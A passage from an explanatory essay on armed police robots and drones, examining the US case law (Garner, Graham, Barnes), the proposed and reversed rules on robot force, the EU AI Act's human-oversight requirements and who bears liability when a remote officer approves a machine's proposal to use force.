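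The change of purpose also raised the risk of waiting for approval. In the board's version, officers hold back from an armed man and can often wait a few seconds for a supervisor to decide. In a school shooting, each second may matter, which is why Campus Guardian Angel does not intend to wait for police permission. A Taser is also less suited to stopping a school shooting. Friedman and colleagues note that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and that Axon had no good way to get the drone through closed doors. Johnson wore an armoured vest in Dallas, so a Taser drone might have failed there too.

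The board's version seems more promising, but it would have to prevent enough shootings to justify any extra force. Suppose a department uses force 1,000 times a year, including ten shootings, and the drone prevents half of those shootings. If total force also rose by 10%, as it did in Chicago after officers received Tasers, there would be five fewer shootings and 100 more uses of force, or 20 for each shooting avoided. Some people would accept that if the extra force were used on dangerous suspects who suffered little lasting harm. It would be much harder to defend if, without the drone, officers would have talked to most of those 100 people instead of using force.

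## What the law asks of the person who approves

American courts would judge an approving officer by whether a reasonable officer with the same information could have used the same force. Courts make allowance for split-second decisions, but that is hard to justify when only a robot is at risk. No court appears to have applied these rules to someone who approved a machine's proposal, so predicting the outcome is partly guesswork. Few American laws or bills on armed police robots require human approval. They mostly ban such robots, sometimes with an exception for emergencies.

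### Garner, Graham and Barnes

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and stopping someone by force is a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Memphis officer who shot a 15-year-old burglary suspect as he climbed a fence, though he appeared to be unarmed. The Court held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they cannot stop him otherwise and have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others. The Court added that they should give a warning where feasible.

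A robot is neither an officer nor one of the "others". If the man in the car park had threatened only the machine, *Garner* would not justify letting it shoot him as he ran away. A Taser would be easier to justify, especially if he was smashing a $200,000 robot, because courts do not usually treat Tasers as deadly force.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) applies the test of reasonableness to all police force, deadly or not. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, went into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out, which made an officer suspicious. Police stopped the car he was in, handcuffed him and ignored his friend's explanation. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries before they learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight,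 and that the officer's motives do not matter.

The opinion also requires courts to allow for the fact that officers often have to make split-second judgements in circumstances that are "tense, uncertain and rapidly evolving". FLETC's *Part II*, a guide from the US government's law enforcement training centres, quotes this passage and explains that the ban on hindsight can also work against an officer. If the officer had learned the next day that Graham had a violent record, he could not have used that in his defence. Although the allowance for split-second judgements comes from *Graham*, the police in that case had time to listen to the friend, so they hardly had to decide in an instant.

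In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging an officer's use of force must consider all the relevant events that led up to it. Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired into the car and killed him. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds and found the shooting lawful. Earlier events can help either side, because they may make an ambiguous movement look more threatening or more innocent.

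The Court did not decide whether Felix had acted reasonably, or whether an officer who helps create the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car, has less excuse for using force. Garrett and Stoughton (2020) want courts to draw on research into police tactics when they judge force, an approach they call a "tactical Fourth Amendment". A court that took this view could ask why a department gave its approving officer only two seconds, as well as what she did in that time.

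### What the approver could know

The approving officer is not on the scene, so a court would have to adapt *Graham* to her. The most natural approach would be to ask what a reasonable officer would have done given the same video, radio and other knowledge of the call.

*Barnes* refers to facts "as then known to the officer", which might exclude much of what the robot recorded. Suppose a side camera caught a phone in a man's hand for half a second while the officer's screen showed only the front view. She would not have known about the phone, so a court that held the side camera's footage against her would be using hindsight. The footage could still be strong evidence against whoever designed the screen.

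Under *Barnes*, it also matters when the officer joined the incident. If she had watched the man for ten minutes, the court could ask what she had learned about him in that time. If an alert had just called her in, she might know only that the software had labelled an object "handgun". That would not necessarily excuse her, because the court could ask whether a reasonable officer would have approved force on so little information when the robot could have waited.

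The software's reliability also matters. In the invented case earlier, only about half of its proposals were right. The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for probable cause, so it is unclear whether such a proposal could justify deadly force by itself. An officer who knew the figure should at least want to see the object. If her department had told her the software was 98% reliable, her mistake might be reasonable, and the department would be at fault for the misleading figure.

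Under *Graham*, the lawfulness of force doesn't depend on what was in the officer's mind, so the Constitution might not require the approver to use any judgement. If she pressed the button by reflex, the force would still be lawful as long as a reasonable officer with the same information could have approved it. A department that wants judgement as well as control would have to write that into its own rules.

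### When nobody operating the robot is in danger

Isaacs and colleagues argue that robots weaken the case for giving police so much latitude. They divide the rules on policing into those that constrain officers and those that empower them. The warrant requirement constrains officers, and it should apply to robots because an arbitrary search does the same harm whoever carries it out. The power to pat down a suspect for weapons, by contrast, exists to protect the officer, so it makes little sense for a robot.

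The law is lenient about officers' decisions partly because they put themselves in danger and must decide quickly under stress and fear. Isaacs and colleagues say this reason has "far less force" when the officer is operating a robot remotely. They are proposing what the law should be, and do not claim that courts have adopted their view.

Their argument is convincing in the car park case if the man is endangering nobody. An officer who approved the Taser after half a second, when she could have watched him for ten minutes, should not be able to use haste as a defence. The argument is weaker when somebody else is in danger. *Graham*'s allowance is based on lack of time as well as fear, and a remote officer has no more time than one in the room when a gunman is aiming at a hostage.

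Courts also should not expect too much of an officer just because she is safe. In the experiment with the plastic balls, officers shot about 12% of surrendering suspects even when the cannon was off. A court that dropped the allowance entirely would require the approving officer to do better in half a second than trained officers did in that test.

A fairer rule might keep the allowance when the suspect caused the hurry and withdraw it when the department did, which could happen if, for example, the department sent officers in beside the robot or programmed a needlessly short time limit. *Barnes* does not require such a rule, but the question it left open allows for one.

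Isaacs and colleagues caution against assuming that police should have armed robots. If a legislature allows these robots, they want much stricter standards than those for human officers. Operators would face strong requirements to de-escalate first, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had approved the force and certified that it complied with the guidelines. They also suggest allowing robotic force only where it replaces deadlier force, and they want an independent public review after every use.

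In a siege, the supervisor would have time to compare the facts with a set of guidelines before certifying the use of force. If a gunman were about to fire, she would hardly have time to do this, and the certificate would become a formality.

### Who must approve under actual rules

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed a policy that let police use robots for deadly force when there was an imminent risk to life that outweighed any other option. Only a few of the department's most senior officers could authorise this. The board reversed the decision in December after a public backlash.

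The two main conditions in the original policy were hard to meet together. An imminent threat leaves little time, but finding a senior officer and explaining the situation could take half a minute or more. The policy would have suited a shooting in progress less well than an incident like the one in Dallas in 2016, where a police chief had hours to decide. EFF says San Francisco's ban was the first of its kind but thinks it does too little because it covers only deadly force.

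The main legal limit on armed drones is federal. Isaacs and colleagues cite a 2018 law that bans weapons on drones unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises an exception. An exception permits a drone to fly armed, but the law does not require anyone to approve a particular shot. The ban covers "dangerous weapons", those readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so it may not cover a drone with pepper gel. It does not apply to robots on the ground. Isaacs and colleagues found that only seven states had their own laws on armed drones in 2023.

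Massachusetts has come closest to a broad state law on armed robots. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes bill H.5444, which would ban making, selling or using armed robots, and using robots to threaten or restrain people. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal or in emergencies involving imminent threats. The briefing mentions reporting duties and warrants, but not a requirement that an officer approve force. If the emergency exception covers weapons, police could use an armed robot without anyone's approval when they have the least time to think.

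The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and it was before a Senate committee in June 2026. The formal session was due to end on 31 July, and it is unclear whether the bill became law. On 30 November, Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) that Americans were realising that no laws protected them from police using armed drones and robots. This suggests that the bill had not become law, but the evidence is weak because his statement also leaves out the federal rule on drones.

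New York City's proposal is simpler. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports on a 2026 bill by council member Jennifer Gutierrez. It would ban the police from using or threatening to use a robot armed with any weapon, and from using any robot in a way likely to injure someone. Its wording closely resembles that of a 2021 bill that Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model for other places. Police department policy already bans armed robots, so the bill would mainly prevent a future commissioner from changing that. It would not cover drones, which seems a serious gap because companies such as Axon and Mithril have concentrated on them.

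| Rule | What it covers | Who approves force | Emergency exception | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, November 2022 | Deadly force by police robots | A few senior officers | Imminent risk to life was the condition for any use | Reversed in December 2022 |
| Federal law, 2018 | Dangerous weapons on drones | Nobody, though the FAA may authorise the armed drone | None for police | In force |
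| Massachusetts H.5444 | Armed robots | Nobody named | Imminent threats | In a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| New York City bill, 2026 | Armed police robots, but not drones | Nobody, because it bans them | None reported | Proposed |
| Isaacs and colleagues | Any force by a police robot | A supervisor, each time | None | Academic proposal |

States also differ over whether the police should be exempt. Some bills make exceptions for bomb squads, while a Montana proposal would also have bound local police (Popular Science, *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*). California's legislature unanimously passed a bill on armed robots in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Mondaq, he thought it would prevent police from using robots in beneficial ways, including some uses of force.

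### European and human rights law

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on the system's maker. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require makers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. An approval screen that gave an officer an unexplained score and one second to respond would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

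Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. Normally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is treated as disproportionate under EU or national law. A national legislature could therefore drop the second check where a false match is most likely to end in force. The check also covers only identity, so it would not catch the error if software correctly recognised a man but mistook his phone for a gun.

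Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2016 that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. Under human rights law, police may intentionally kill someone only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Heyns thought this judgement required more personal involvement than decisions about attacks in war, and he pointed out that police, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public.

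Heyns was more open to automation under meaningful human control. He argued that when a machine gives a person more control over force, that person should be held to a higher standard of responsibility. This supports Isaacs and colleagues' view that remote officers deserve less leniency, but only if the control is real. If an officer has less time to veto the use of force than she needs to react, the weapon is autonomous in Heyns's sense and she is not responsible for the force it uses.

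### Ban, moratorium or supervised use

EFF wants cities and states to stop buying armed drones and robots, and to forbid police from using any robot to hurt people. The ban would cover robots' use of pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and ramming. One of EFF's best reasons is that police tend to find new uses for equipment they acquired for emergencies. In its campaign against San Francisco's policy, it gave the example of military-grade drones flying over protests. EFF also points out that whether police arm their drones currently depends more on manufacturers' promises than on law.

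A ban is also easier to enforce than an approval rule, because an inspector can see whether a robot has a weapon but cannot easily tell whether an officer thought before approving force. Some manufacturers also favour a ban. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their products, and Boston Dynamics testified in favour of the Massachusetts legislation.

The obvious drawback of a ban is that, in rare cases, an armed robot would have saved someone. Isaacs and colleagues worry that one such case could cause a rush to abandon regulation altogether.

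The Policing Project would prohibit all robotic force for now, including less-lethal force. It thinks that poor oversight and officers' protection from liability make such force too risky, and that researchers know too little about its effects. It suggests a task force could set standards for safety and accuracy and decide which safeguards must be in place before police robots may use force.

This position fits the evidence well, since nobody seems to have tested how often officers would catch a robot's mistakes. The proposed wording bans weapons intended for use against a person, so a department could probably still run simulator trials and drills with a disabled weapon. But more research would not fix poor oversight, and a moratorium without an end date might effectively become a ban.

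A rule could allow police robots to use force only when an officer is on the scene. Axon's design for Project ION came close to this, because the drone's operator would normally have been there. The legal drawback is that an operator in danger, unlike a remote one, has a strong claim to *Graham*'s allowance for decisions made under threat.

Supporters of wider use with remote approval hope that robots with Tasers or irritants would replace some police shootings, and say that an armed robot might be the only way to stop a killer in time. The Policing Project reports that many of them say they have no present plan to deploy such robots but do not want to rule them out. Newsom's veto followed similar reasoning.

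This option has the largest potential benefit and depends most on the approving officer. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, told CBS News that officers at a distance "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're doing". Her concern is plausible but untested. If a department collected figures on how often remote officers refuse unjustified proposals, supporters could use them to respond.

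### Who takes the blame

If the approving officer made a mistake, the victim might have trouble winning compensation from her. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from lawsuits unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues write that, in practice, courts look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts. They cite the case of a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had forbidden police to release a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court decided that the two cases were not similar enough.

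Almost all of the first cases about approved robot force would involve new facts, so an officer could have immunity even if she was careless. Police employers also usually pay any damages an officer owes.

But she could still lose her job or face prosecution. The department and the manufacturer would each benefit from pointing out that she pressed the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

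Whether that blame is fair depends partly on what happens if the officer does nothing. Under an approval step, the robot will not fire unless she approves, so she can wait if she is short of time. If she approves force after a glimpse of a blurred object, it is reasonable to ask why she didn't wait. American courts rarely hold police liable for failing to protect somebody from an attacker, so the law gives her little reason to approve when in doubt. Her department might give her one, though, if it disciplined officers for hesitating.

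Under a veto step, the robot fires unless an officer objects. If it waited only two seconds, an officer called in by the alert would probably object too late. American courts generally hold officers responsible for failing to stop a colleague's excessive force only if they had a realistic chance to intervene. By that standard, the officer called in by the alert should not be liable, and the victim would have to seek compensation from the department or the manufacturer.

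Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing liability according to what went wrong:

- If police use a working robot maliciously, they should be liable.
- If the robot malfunctions during a proper task, liability should usually fall on the manufacturer.
- If the robot completes its task in an unexpected and harmful way, both might be liable.

A wrongly approved shot doesn't fit neatly into any of these. The software misread the phone, which looks like a malfunction, but an officer then confirmed the mistake. Isaacs and colleagues would hold manufacturers liable for leaving out a safety lock if a pattern of misuse had made the harm foreseeable. The same reasoning could apply to a screen that hid the suspect's hand or gave the officer too little time to answer.

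They also suggest that more automation should mean more liability for operators, which is roughly the opposite of their view on self-driving cars. They want to discourage police from handing judgements about human behaviour to machines. This makes sense as an incentive for departments, because departments choose how much to automate. It would be perverse to apply it to an individual officer, because she would bear more blame when she had less control.

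A city might be a better target for a lawsuit because it does not have qualified immunity, but the victim has to show that an official policy or custom caused the violation. A written rule that gave officers two seconds to respond would be an official policy. If the department's own tests had shown that most officers needed longer, the victim would have a fairly strong argument.

Good records would help courts decide who was at fault. The Policing Project wants human operators to decide how a robot interacts with people and the system to log their commands automatically. But it notes that courts have probably not yet had a chance to define how much control an operator needs. A log containing only "approved, 9:14 p.m." would make the officer look fully responsible. The log should also include what her screen showed, how long she saw it, the confidence level the software reported, and how she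 had responded to its earlier proposals.

Isaacs and colleagues also propose a way to compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. Manufacturers and police departments would pay into a fund modelled on the American programme for people injured by vaccines, and qualified immunity would not apply to claims against it. A man whom a robot shocked because he was holding a phone could then receive money even if the approving officer had acted reasonably. Regulators could base each product's contribution partly on past successful claims, so a manufacturer whose approval screen kept misleading officers would pay more.
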